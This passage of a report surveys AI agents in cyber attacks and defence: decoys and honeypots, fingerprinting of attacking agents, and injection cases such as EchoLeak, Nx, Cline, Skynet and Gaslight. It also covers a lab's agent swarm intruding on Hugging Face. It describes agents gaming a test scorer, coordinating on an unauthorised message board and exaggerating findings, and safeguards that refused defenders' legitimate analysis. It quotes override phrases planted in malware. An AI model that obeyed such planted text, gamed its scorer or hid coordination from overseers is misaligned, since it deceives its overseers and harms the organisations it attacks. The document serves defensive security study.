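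The usual argument for decoys is that honest users have no reason to touch them. Roh and colleagues tested this by sending a harmless web crawler to the application after each attack. In 117 runs, the router never confirmed the crawler as an attacker. It marked the crawler as suspect twice, because one application had many broken links. But the crawler only followed links, while customers would also log in, search and upload files. If the router wrongly confirmed a customer as an attacker, that customer would stay on the copy, because the router never reverses a decision.

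Business agents may be more likely than people to set off decoys. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent already had the correct key but opened the debugging page, used the fake key it found there and lost its access. In another test, a legitimate agent running on a different model saw the fake key but didn't use it. Two runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a company may have to test its decoys on its own agents. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block used in the experiment.

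### Identifying the model and software behind an attack

Defenders can also use decoys to find out what is attacking them, as Pasquini and colleagues did with the password services in *Say Shibboleth*. One service requires the agent to name its model in what looks like a normal part of the connection process. It then asks the agent to justify each request in at least 80 characters.

Agents often give false names, usually those of older models, so the researchers take the first plausible name that isn't on a list of common false ones. That name was correct in 89 per cent of runs. If no name is usable, they compare short sequences of letters in the agent's writing with samples from known models. Combining the two methods gives the accuracy of about 90 per cent mentioned earlier. When the researchers told agents to lie about their model, the names became unreliable but the writing was still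 useful evidence.

Writing style reveals much less about the harness, the software around the model. Pasquini and colleagues instead look for differences in how harnesses handle data. Hermes Agent, for example, hides the middle of certain passwords before the model reads them, so a login attempt with a shortened password suggests that Hermes Agent is in use. Other clues include how long the harness waits for a slow reply. Fixed rules based on such clues correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92 per cent of runs.

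A defender could use the answers to link attacks that share an unusual combination of model and harness, or to test decoys against the model it faces. If the model runs on a company's servers, the defender could report the attack to that company. The method can't identify the people responsible, since many groups may use the same model and harness. With the writing test, the defender can only choose among models for which it has samples.

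Pasquini and colleagues avoid putting prompt injections in these services because a capable model may notice one and realise that the whole system is fake. An ordinary-looking form is less likely to reveal the deception.

### Attackers who know what to look for

Most of these experiments gave the attacker little or no help in spotting decoys. Roh and colleagues told their attacker to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, but didn't explain how to recognise a decoy. *Rouxii* tests what happens when the operator does explain this.

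The paper's attacking agent, also called Rouxii, explored small networks using one of three open models. The networks contained up to three open-source honeypots: Cowrie, which imitates a login server; Conpot, which imitates an industrial controller; and GasPot, which imitates a fuel-tank monitor. The researchers ran two versions of the agent with the same tools, but explained the known signs of these honeypots in only one version's instructions.

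Each version of the agent faced 1,008 decoy services. The version that was told what the signs meant identified 97 per cent of them, compared with 19 per cent for the other. Both encountered the signs almost equally often, so the difference came from the explanation. An attacker can therefore defeat a widely used honeypot by adding text to the agent's instructions, without retraining the model.

Better detection didn't make the agent more likely to mistake real systems for decoys. The informed version wrongly called a real login server a honeypot in 1 of 142 cases (0.7 per cent), and the other version did so in 7 of 142. At these rates, an informed agent exploring 1,000 real servers and 20 decoys would identify about 19 of the decoys and wrongly reject about seven real servers. But the researchers tested only one kind of real service and had no real industrial equipment to measure false alarms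 on.

General suspicion may hurt the attacker more. The researchers asked each version what it would attack next, then told it that honeypots were present and asked again. The informed version dropped 40.1 per cent of the targets it had planned to attack, and the other version dropped 23.0 per cent. These targets included real services and decoys, and the paper doesn't report how many were real. Each real target the agent drops helps the defender, even if the defender has planted very few decoys.

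People also become less effective when they suspect deception. *Rouxii* cites a study of 130 professional security testers. Those who knew decoys might be present made less progress and worked harder, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys.

### Custom-built decoys

Rouxii's instructions describe products whose code anyone can study. AgentSnare has fewer fixed features to describe, because it writes its decoys to suit the application and the agent's behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested AgentSnare against Rouxii running on GPT-5.4. The agent broke into three of the 15 applications when they had no defence, one when HoneyLLMd protected them, and none when AgentSnare did.

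Three successes without a defence are too few to show much about prevention. How the agent spent its time is better evidence. Rouxii, which had advice about decoys, used 39.6 per cent of its actions inside AgentSnare's decoy, about the same as the 37.7 per cent for an agent on the same model without the advice. But 77.6 per cent of Rouxii's completion claims relied on decoy evidence, compared with 96.5 per cent for the other agent. The advice seems to have made Rouxii more careful about what it reported, but not to have helped it leave the decoy. The test doesn't show what would happen if the attacker had studied AgentSnare itself.

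Custom decoys can still contain mistakes. ARTEX treated one of Roh and colleagues' decoy pages as suspicious because the page reported a successful connection even to a closed port. The decoys also had different internal names from the real applications they copied, and these names appeared in ARTEX's commands or results in seven runs. ARTEX didn't seem to recognise the names as signs of a decoy, but an operator who read the logs could have told it to look for them next time.

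Customising decoys makes such knowledge harder to reuse, because a flaw in one company's decoy may not exist in another's. It also costs the defender more. Planning the decoys for one application cost Roh and colleagues only about $2 and took 7 to 16 minutes, but the defender also has to run and isolate a second copy of the application.

An attacker who identifies a decoy can also sabotage it. The *Rouxii* researchers found that one malformed message froze Conpot while its network ports still appeared open, and that Conpot logged nothing. A company that depends on Conpot for alerts could therefore lose them without noticing, because a basic check would still show the honeypot as running. With GasPot, an intruder could rename the imitated fuel station "GASPOT DETECTED", and the honeypot would show that name to later visitors. When the informed version of the agent could sabotage a honeypot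 it had found, it did so in 655 of 663 cases.

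## Recorded attacks on defenders' deployed agents

Public records about attacks on companies' AI agents contain three kinds of case. A demonstrated flaw is one that researchers found in a real product and the vendor fixed, with no known victims. An attempt is text that somebody outside a laboratory planted to manipulate an AI system, without evidence that it worked. A loss is an attack that harmed an organisation or its customers. Demonstrated flaws and attempts are common, but well-documented losses are rare.

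### EchoLeak and other demonstrated flaws

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found they could steal data through it by sending an employee a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how the attack worked.

The email was worded as an ordinary request to its human recipient, so it got past the classifier Microsoft used to catch prompt injections. The attack took effect when the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The email then led Copilot to put the most sensitive information it had found into the web address of an image, and to not mention the email in its answer.

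Microsoft's software removed ordinary links from Copilot's answers but missed links written in a less common format. The employee's browser automatically loaded an image in the answer. The browser would have blocked a request to an unknown server, so the researchers routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service that it allowed. That service passed the image's address, which contained the stolen data, to the researchers' server. The employee saw at most a broken image.

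Copilot could read any email or file that the employee could. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip such links and images from incoming material, and options that reportedly limit Copilot's use of messages from outside the company. These changes restrict what hostile text can reach or do but don't make the model better at detecting it.

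Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an injection "weaponized" to take data from an AI system in commercial use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US government's vulnerability database rated it at 7.5. Both scores measure potential harm. Microsoft runs Copilot, the affected product, so it was well placed to look for earlier attacks, but outsiders can't repeat the check.

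A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. An attacker could hide instructions in an email for the agent to find sensitive messages and then visit a web address containing what it had found. The agent made that visit from its provider's servers, so the victim's browser and security software might not have recorded it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and the fix came in early August. As with EchoLeak, there is no public evidence of victims.

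Some flaws can be exploited without the model obeying hostile text. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes one that the security company's researchers found in Claude Code. A settings file hidden in a software project could run an attacker's command as soon as the agent opened the project, before the developer had seen the file. The harness ran the command, so even a model that resisted every injection would not have prevented the attack. The flaw has since been patched, but months later a worm, malware that copies itself between machines, was planting itself in Claude Code and other coding tools.

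### Nx and the victims' own coding agents

Malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, appeared on 26 August 2025, when developers were downloading it 4.6 million times a week (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025, *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*). An attacker had stolen the publishing token, a kind of password that let the Nx team release new versions. Kurmi (2025), writing for the security company StepSecurity, reports that the malicious versions stayed online for just over five hours.

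The malware copied passwords and access tokens from each developer's machine and published them in a new public folder on the victim's account on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. It also looked for three coding agents, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and started any it found with their permission checks switched off. It told each agent to list files that might contain secrets, such as cryptocurrency wallets, and then tried to upload those files.

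Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, a security company's analysis of the leaked data, makes it possible to separate the agents' contribution from the rest:

| How the data leaked | Victims | What leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Malware copied tokens and passwords directly | Over 1,700 users | Over 2,000 working secrets |
| Malware used the victim's coding agent to find files | 225 users in Wiz's sample | Over 20,000 files, with fewer than 100 working secrets |
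| Attacker later used the stolen GitHub tokens | At least 480 accounts | Over 6,700 private code repositories |
| Attacker used two more compromised accounts | One organisation | Over 500 code repositories |

The agents found only a small share of the secrets, and the AI step stole data in under a quarter of cases. About half of the victims had one of the three agents installed, and some of those agents weren't properly set up. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Almost a quarter of Gemini's searches failed because its default settings limited it to the project folder. In many other cases, the agent searched only Nx's folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

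The attacker rewrote the request at least twice during the attack. One version told the agent that it was doing an authorised penetration test, but Wiz found that this phrase led to refusals. The espionage group that Anthropic exposed had used a similar story successfully on Claude, so such a claim can help or hurt an attacker depending on how they use it.

The Nx attack caused a serious loss, and the attackers used defenders' agents to carry it out. Malware already running on the victim's machine prompted the agent as a user would, so this was not a prompt injection, and training the agent to distrust web pages and files would not have helped. The malware searched for tokens without an agent and could have searched for files the same way. Using agents made its search more flexible, but most of the damage would have happened without them.

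More than 24 hours after GitHub removed the public folders, almost 90 per cent of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked. GitHub then cancelled most of them, and by the evening of 30 August about 5 per cent still worked. When Wiz wrote its analysis, over 40 per cent of the stolen tokens for publishing packages were still valid, so the attacker could have used them to start similar attacks on other software.

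### Cline and a hijack through an issue title

The theft of Cline's publishing token is a clearer case of a hijacked business agent. Cline is a coding agent, and its developers used a second agent, running on Claude, to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) that people post on its GitHub page. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that any GitHub user could start this sorting agent by opening an issue. The agent had permission to run commands and edit files. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could hijack it by writing instructions in an issue's title.

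According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, an unknown attacker combined this weakness with cache poisoning. GitHub can save files from one automated job and reuse them in another. If an attacker alters the saved files, a later job with more powerful permissions may run them. This reportedly gave the attacker the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline.

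On 17 February 2026, the attacker used a publishing token to release an unauthorised version of Cline that installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' machines without their consent. The release stayed online for about eight hours. It was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which relays a report by the Grith blog. The number of people affected may be lower, because automated systems also download packages.

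Cline withdrew the release and cancelled the token the same day. It described OpenClaw as non-malicious and found no evidence that the attack had exposed users' data. The known harm was therefore small, but the attacker could have used the same token to release a program that stole passwords, as the Nx attacker did.

Making the agent harder to hijack would have protected Cline only to a limited extent, because anyone could open another issue and try again. Narrower permissions would have helped more. An agent that sorts bug reports needs to read and label them, but it doesn't need to run arbitrary commands on a system that shares files with the release process.

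Attackers also target the servers on which organisations run AI. Check Point Research reports that a flaw in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines, left about 300,000 servers leaking prompts and passwords. In a campaign called ShadowRay 2.0, attackers took over unsecured AI computing clusters and used the owners' computing power to mine cryptocurrency. They did not have to deceive a model to do this.

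### Malware that addresses the AI analysing it

Almost all public cases involving security agents are attempted attacks rather than successful ones. In June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a program called Skynet to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products. The program contained a message telling any AI that read it to forget its earlier instructions, act as a calculator and reply "NO MALWARE DETECTED". Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that the message failed against both models its researchers tried, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, which continued the analysis.

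Skynet may not have been working malware. It collected files but printed them on the screen instead of sending them to anyone, and it set up resources that it never used. Check Point's researchers thought it looked like an experiment or a detached component, and could only guess why its author had included the message.

In March 2026, Cloudflare discovered scripts that customers were using to turn its servers into proxies, relays that hide where internet traffic comes from. Its security team had noticed a surge in these scripts. One contained thousands of lines of repeated comments, labeled as notices to AI reviewers, describing the code as legitimate and safe in several languages, including Spanish, Croatian and Estonian.

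Cloudflare found the script during routine analysis, where the comments meant to protect it made it stand out. Cloudflare doesn't report whether its AI reviewer had approved similar scripts earlier. In its later experiment, small numbers of such comments made almost no difference to detection on average once file size was taken into account.

Scammers have also targeted AI systems that review adverts and emails. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes a page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount. Hidden text told the AI reviewer that a compliance team had already checked the advert, and repeated the word "APPROVED". Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this trick worked on a real advert reviewer. In 2026, Check Point Research reported phishing campaigns that used invisible text to try to get past AI email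 filters.

Gaslight, which became public in June 2026, is more elaborate than Skynet. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, published the original analysis, *macOS.Gaslight* (2026). It describes Mac malware that steals browser data and a copy of the user's password store, and gives its operator remote control. SentinelLABS links Gaslight with high confidence to a cluster of malware aligned with North Korea.

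Gaslight contains 38 fake system messages. Most report problems such as expired tokens, full disks and insufficient memory, and some warn of injection attacks. Markers around the messages imitate those an analysis program might use to separate a malware sample from the model's instructions. A model that treats the messages as evidence that its own session is failing may abandon the analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue.

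It is unknown whether this works. SentinelLABS examined the code but doesn't report testing the messages on a model. In a follow-up, *New Gaslight malware uses prompt injection to evade AI analysis* (2026), the Mac security software maker Moonlock describes the trick as a threat to AI security tools but doesn't report a test either.

The question can't be answered from the antivirus results. Somebody uploaded Gaslight to VirusTotal on 22 May, and on 23 June none of the site's conventional scanners flagged it. By 30 June, 29 security vendors had flagged it. Conventional scanners look for known patterns in a file and don't follow written messages, so text aimed at a language model probably didn't delay them.

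Skynet's failure is also weak evidence that Gaslight would fail, because Skynet gave the model an obvious command, while Gaslight imitates the model's working environment. In the OpenSec experiments, injections that fitted the incident worked much more often than crude ones. Even if Gaslight's messages stop a model, the malware gets through only if the analysis software treats a missing verdict as a pass.

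Other malware authors have used simpler versions of the trick. SentinelLABS mentions a password stealer from the Hades campaign that opens with a fake injection meant to confuse AI analysis, and leaked code from the Shai-Hulud malware that contains a string intended to stop Claude Code from examining it. Like Tracebit's forbidden texts, such additions take almost no effort to make.

### How common injections are

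The most widely quoted evidence of growth in attacks comes from Check Point Research's 2026 report. The company reported that detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1 per cent of everything it observed in May. Its summary of the report describes this as nearly 1 per cent of "observed prompts". The detection rate for short malicious prompts stayed roughly level.

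Check Point counts a detection when its software classifies a prompt as malicious, whether or not a model obeyed the prompt or anybody lost data. It infers that many of the long prompts were indirect injections, because agents put large blocks of outside text into their prompts, which tends to make injections from files and web pages long. It didn't trace each long prompt to a hostile page or document, and length alone doesn't distinguish an indirect injection from a long hostile text that a user pasted in.

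The rise implies a rate of about 0.2 per cent in March. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless prompts would produce the May figure even if there were no attacks. A constant rate of false alarms couldn't explain a fivefold rise, but the rate may have risen. Check Point says prompts grew to include more outside content as companies adopted agents, and longer prompts may give a detector more chances to make a mistake. The published chart shows a monthly median, with no explanation of what it is a median of or how long a prompt has to be to count as long. The figure is therefore reasonable evidence that more suspicious text is reaching AI systems, but weak evidence about how fast attacks are growing.

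Surveys of the web give a much lower rate. Check Point Research cites a study that scanned 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 15,300 planted injections, or roughly one for every 78,000 addresses. About 70 per cent were in parts of the page that visitors don't see. The two rates are compatible because the study counted pages whether or not an agent read them, while Check Point counted text that its customers' systems were processing.

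Many of the planted texts aren't criminal. Website owners and marketers use them to get AI tools to describe a product favourably, and others are pranks or attempts to stop automated copying. Unit 42's examples include a request for a flan recipe, and its article opens with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the examples. A simple search for instructions addressed to AI could count that notice as an attack.

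More harmful examples exist. Check Point Research cites separate work that verified ten cases on the web aimed at fraud, destroying data or stealing API keys. Unit 42 found pages that tried to make agents send payments, delete data or reveal private information. Unit 42 rates each attempt by its intended effect because it has little information about which ones succeeded, so a "critical" rating can describe an attack that never worked.

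### Injection tools for sale

Criminals have begun to sell tools that write prompt injections. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for programs that generate hostile emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) dates Proofpoint's research to July 2026.

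Some calendars add an invitation automatically, before the recipient accepts it. An agent that uses its calendar tool to summarise the day's meetings will then read any text injected into the invitation. The employee doesn't have to click on anything, which older scams required. In Proofpoint's example, the text contains instructions to upload financial data and then delete those instructions.

Some of the tools are crude. One PDF contains a command to stop everything and send all spreadsheets to an outside address, but Proofpoint doubts that an agent would process text in that part of the file. Advertisements for such tools are evidence only that sellers expect buyers. According to Check Point Research, an earlier criminal market in chatbots without safeguards grew and then shrank as buyers found the products weak.

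Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and says it has not yet seen hidden-text emails used regularly or on a large scale. It suggests that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works well. If that is right, few losses have been recorded partly because attackers still find it profitable to deceive people, and the number could rise quickly once agents become easier or more valuable targets than their owners. The tools would then let criminals use the technique even if they couldn't write an injection themselves.

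### What the public record misses

Most of these figures come from companies that sell protection. They have data mainly on their own customers, who may be larger or more cautious than the average organisation, and they benefit when readers take the threat seriously. Proofpoint's admission that criminals still mostly target people is more credible because it goes against the company's commercial interest.

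Failed attempts are also easier to find than successful ones. The text in Skynet or Gaslight stays in the file, where any researcher can read it. The only trace of a successful hijack may be an ordinary action that the agent was permitted to take, such as opening a document or visiting a website. In ShadowLeak, even the record of the website visit could have been outside the victim's control. If text in a malware sample causes an AI reviewer to label the sample harmless, a human analyst might never see it.

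The two best-documented losses, Nx and Cline, both left public evidence. The Nx malware published its victims' secrets on GitHub, and Cline's attacker released a package that anybody could download. A mail agent that forwarded a contract to a competitor would leave no public evidence, and a company that discovered the leak might have reasons to keep it private. The public record therefore probably overstates the share of losses involving open-source software and understates losses through mail and document agents, by an amount nobody can calculate from public data.

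Even victims may not know they have been attacked. After the Nx attack, Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations whose secrets had already appeared on a public website. The vast majority said this was the first they had heard of it.

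## What AI-run intrusions show about attackers' own exposure

Attackers' agents leave records too, and who holds them depends on where the model runs. A company such as Anthropic can log every request customers send to its models. If an attacker uses somebody else's AI server, its owner can read the traffic. If the attacker runs a model on its own machines, investigators may have only the traces in the victim's network.

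### What a model provider can see and stop

In the 2025 espionage campaign, the operators divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a server or checking a password. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the copy of Claude that carried it out had no information about the wider purpose. This helped the campaign avoid detection for a while, but Anthropic reports that the sustained activity eventually led to its detection.

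The pattern across many requests revealed much more than any single request. At its peak, the system made thousands of requests and carried out several operations per second, faster than any person could work. The amount of data going into Claude was also far out of proportion to the amount of text it produced. Anthropic took this as evidence that the agent was analysing stolen information rather than explaining things to a human reader.

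The records even showed how the campaign's operators spent their time. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours to find a flaw and build an attack on it, then an operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude searched a database for 2 to 6 hours before an operator took 5 to 20 minutes to decide which data to steal.

None of the targets could have seen all this from its own network. Anthropic could see activity against all of them and warn the organisations affected. But it could see only what passed through Claude, so it would have missed any part of the campaign that used another company's model.

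Anthropic could also interrupt the attack by banning accounts, but a ban doesn't remove an intruder from a network. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed access to some networks to other teams once the first stage was complete. Only the victims could shut those teams out, so Anthropic's warnings were as important as its bans.

The group probably didn't lose much software either. It relied mainly on free, open-source hacking tools, and its own programming mostly connected those tools to Claude. The connections used the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that also works with other companies' models, so the group could probably have switched models without starting again. Anthropic doesn't report whether the group came back.

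Claude invented passwords and exaggerated its findings, so the operators had to check every result. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They could also help or hurt a defender who plants false passwords. Operators used to invented passwords may dismiss a planted one as another of the agent's mistakes, but they have to try it to find out, and the attempt raises an alert.

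Nobody seems to have attacked the agent itself. Anthropic's report mentions no victim that tried to mislead it with planted text or decoys.

Anthropic has reported other misuse as well. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware research, links 37 of Anthropic's labels for tracked groups to Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. The report covers misuse in general, so these groups may not all have carried out break-ins, but the count suggests that many people who misuse AI still rely on a provider that can watch them.

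### Attackers who borrow other people's AI servers

An attacker can avoid a provider's monitoring by taking over an AI server that its owner has left open to the internet. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, studied this with honeypots, or decoy systems. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes decoys that imitated model servers, AI gateways and agents, and ran on several cloud services around the world.

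Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 recorded attack attempts. Zenity found that attackers were using hijacked AI servers to run offensive agents against real organisations, without the servers' owners knowing. It compares this to hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency.

An attacker who runs an agent on someone else's AI server reveals more than one who uses someone else's computer to mine cryptocurrency. The agent's harness sends the model the whole context at every turn, including the attacker's instructions, so the server's owner, or a defender who set the server up as a decoy, could read all of it.

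An incident from August 2026 shows how much a model server's owner can learn from an agent that connects to it. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, a diary entry from a group that monitors attacks on the internet, describes a honeypot that imitated a model server. An adversary found it and added it to a service that offered other people "free" AI models. A real coding agent then connected and sent the honeypot its session history, the contents of folders on its user's machine and a list of the tools it could use.

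Nothing shows that the agent's user was an attacker. The user may have been a programmer looking for a free model. But a criminal's agent would have sent the same kinds of information.

The owner of such a server could also take control of the agent by writing tool calls, which the harness would run as if they came from the model. This wouldn't require a prompt injection, and training a model to resist injections wouldn't prevent it, because the agent would no longer be using the model its user intended. Only checks in the harness, such as a sandbox or a person who approves each command, could limit the damage. The SANS honeypot didn't do this and triggered none of the agent's tools.

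### Attackers who run their own models

An attacker can avoid both problems by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own hardware. No provider can then read the agent's requests or ban the account. Almost everything investigators learned about the espionage campaign came from the provider's access to such requests.

In return, the attacker has to buy or rent enough computing power, which may be expensive for a campaign that performs several operations per second against many targets. If it rents, it still depends on a company that holds payment records and can switch off the machines, even if that company never looks at the prompts. The attacker also has to keep its server secure. The Ollama flaw, for example, would have exposed a criminal's server as easily as a company's.

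Attackers may also lose more if investigators get into their own servers than if they are banned from a model, because the investigators may find the agent's notes and the stolen passwords.

The victim can still record what the agent does on the victim's network, and these records can show that an agent is at work even if they don't identify its model. ZeroHunt describes a 2026 intrusion that the cloud security company Sysdig investigated. The attacker copied a database table that it could not have known about beforehand, which suggests that something was choosing targets during the intrusion. The attacker first used a set of cloud passwords 48 minutes after obtaining them, and later copied the data in 113 seconds through eight simultaneous connections.

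According to ZeroHunt, the agent probably spent the 48 minutes working out what to do, but the pause could also have come from an operator who was slow to approve the next step. People gave such approvals at some stages of the espionage campaign. Either way, the pause gave the defender time to cancel the passwords. Nobody could have stepped in during the 113 seconds of copying, so any response at that stage would have had to be automatic.

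### How Hugging Face detected its intruders

Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company didn't yet know who was responsible or which model the agents used. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own and that it had been testing their hacking skills. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

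According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July and stayed for about two and a half days, until the company cut off their access on Monday 13 July. The wider campaign, which began on other organisations' systems, lasted about four and a half days.

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real threats from the many false alarms among its security alerts. The company credits this system with uncovering the intrusion by connecting several signals. But *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze of Hugging Face's later technical report, describes a slower process. Several security tools had detected signs of the intrusion, but nothing raised the alerts to the proper severity, so Hugging Face did not connect the signs while the attack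 was under way.

The two accounts are compatible if the system made the connection late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches staff "in minutes, any day of the week", which suggests that signals didn't reach staff that quickly over the weekend of the attack. By noze's figures, 11,569 of the agents' 17,613 recorded actions, or almost two-thirds, were on that Saturday and Sunday.

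This was an ordinary alerting failure. Hugging Face reports no attempt to manipulate the AI that sorted the alerts, and the attacking agents didn't need to manipulate it. A security agent can identify an intruder and still fail to stop it if nobody sees the warning.

### Reconstructing 17,000 actions

Hugging Face recovered a log of the agents' actions. The company's animated replay of the attack gives a total of 17,613 actions, which the company sorted into about 6,280 groups. At one minute per action, a person would need more than seven 40-hour weeks to read them all.

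Hugging Face used analysis agents instead. They built a timeline, listed the passwords and keys the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours rather than the usual days.

The intruders had encoded much of their traffic, which made the stolen secrets harder to find. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the team found after working out the encoding. Missing any is dangerous because an intruder can return with any password that the victim fails to replace.

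The intruders passed commands and stolen data through public websites, including datasets on Hugging Face's own platform, rather than through a server of their own. This made the traffic harder to spot among legitimate visits, but it left some evidence on systems the victim controlled.

### Commercial models that refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which had to include many real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and writes that their safeguards treated analysing an attack the same as carrying one out.

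The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines. This also kept the attack data, and the passwords it contained, within the company's systems. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes the investigation with this model in detail. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it, but says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

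The intruders had no such trouble because OpenAI had reduced its models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks in order to measure their full abilities. Criminals can't usually get a leading commercial model with its refusals reduced in this way.

The refusals show that an attacker can disable a defender's AI without meaning to. Tracebit's researchers had to search for texts that would halt an attacking agent, but at Hugging Face, the material an attack normally leaves behind was enough to halt the defenders' models. A criminal could deliberately add more material that triggers refusals to slow down an investigation. Hugging Face doesn't report how much time it lost to the refusals.

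OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work. A victim that applies only after a break-in has to wait for approval, and an exemption granted by one company doesn't change another's filters. Exemptions may also cover only some subjects, as Tracebit's did.

A small company might struggle to copy Hugging Face's solution. In the comments on Hugging Face's announcement, one reader asked whether a firm without powerful servers would be helpless in the same position. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four small desktop machines built for AI. Even if that is right, the firm would need somebody who could set them up during an emergency.

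### What the operator's records added

Hugging Face could reconstruct what the agents did, but it couldn't tell from its own evidence who was running them. OpenAI made the connection through passwords the agents had left behind. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer worried about its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems. On 20 July, its investigators found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored in an account on another company's service.

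When OpenAI passed these on, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. The agents left enough evidence to connect the attack to its source, but the two companies had to compare their findings to see the connection.

OpenAI's alert came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Anthropic's espionage case shows how much the company that runs a model can see, but in this case OpenAI ran the model and was slower than the victim. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it applies to customers, but the delay does show that someone has to examine a provider's records before they can protect anyone.

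Once investigators examined the records, they learned things that no victim could have found out. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

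The transcripts also show that most of the agents whose reasoning the investigators examined were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The investigators had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of the transcripts, so the details are less certain than the broad findings.

The agents' message board may have been a weakness that a defender could exploit. A single agent gave out hundreds of assignments through the board, and other agents passed them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received a task that started with this coordinator. An outsider who could write to the board might have redirected many agents at once. Nobody tried this, so it isn't clear whether the agents would have noticed an impostor.

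### Why these agents are an imperfect guide to criminals

No person chose Hugging Face as a target or planned to make money from the attack. According to noze, the data confirmed stolen included five datasets with solutions to hacking exercises, and the intruders left customers' models and datasets alone. Criminals would have looked for data to sell or systems to hold to ransom, so they might have done more damage with the same access.

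Many of the agents tried to disguise their cheating from the scorer, but Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A criminal would care much more about hiding from the victim's staff, and might avoid taking thousands of actions in a single day.

Cost is another difference. OpenAI paid for the computing power to run tens of thousands of agents in these tests, which few criminal groups could afford today. However, OpenAI expects criminals to adopt large groups of cooperating agents and calls this a credible near-term threat.

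It is also unclear how much the defenders did to end the attack. Many of the agents stopped early on 12 July because their runs ended, and Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. Recorded actions fell from 7,677 on Saturday to 3,892 on Sunday, before Hugging Face cut off access on Monday. A criminal operator would probably have restarted the agents. The incident is therefore better evidence about detecting and investigating a large group of agents than about removing one.

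### What honeypots have caught

Honeypots that anyone on the internet can attack make it easier to look for deliberate criminal use. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, built one to find AI agents among ordinary hackers. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes how the researchers imitated a server that accepts remote logins and added prompt injections to its replies. A conventional hacking script ignores the injected text, while an agent may follow it.

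A person might also read the text and follow it out of curiosity, so the researchers measured how quickly the reply came. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post about the project, calls a visitor a "potential" agent if it passes only the injection test, and a "confirmed" agent if it passes the timing test too. The project has published several running totals:

| Source | Attempts recorded | Potential agents | Confirmed agents |
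|---|---|---|---|
| *Hunting for AI Hackers* | 7,584,034 | 7 | 1 |
| *LLM Agent Honeypot* | 8,130,731 | 8 | Not given |
| Project website | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |

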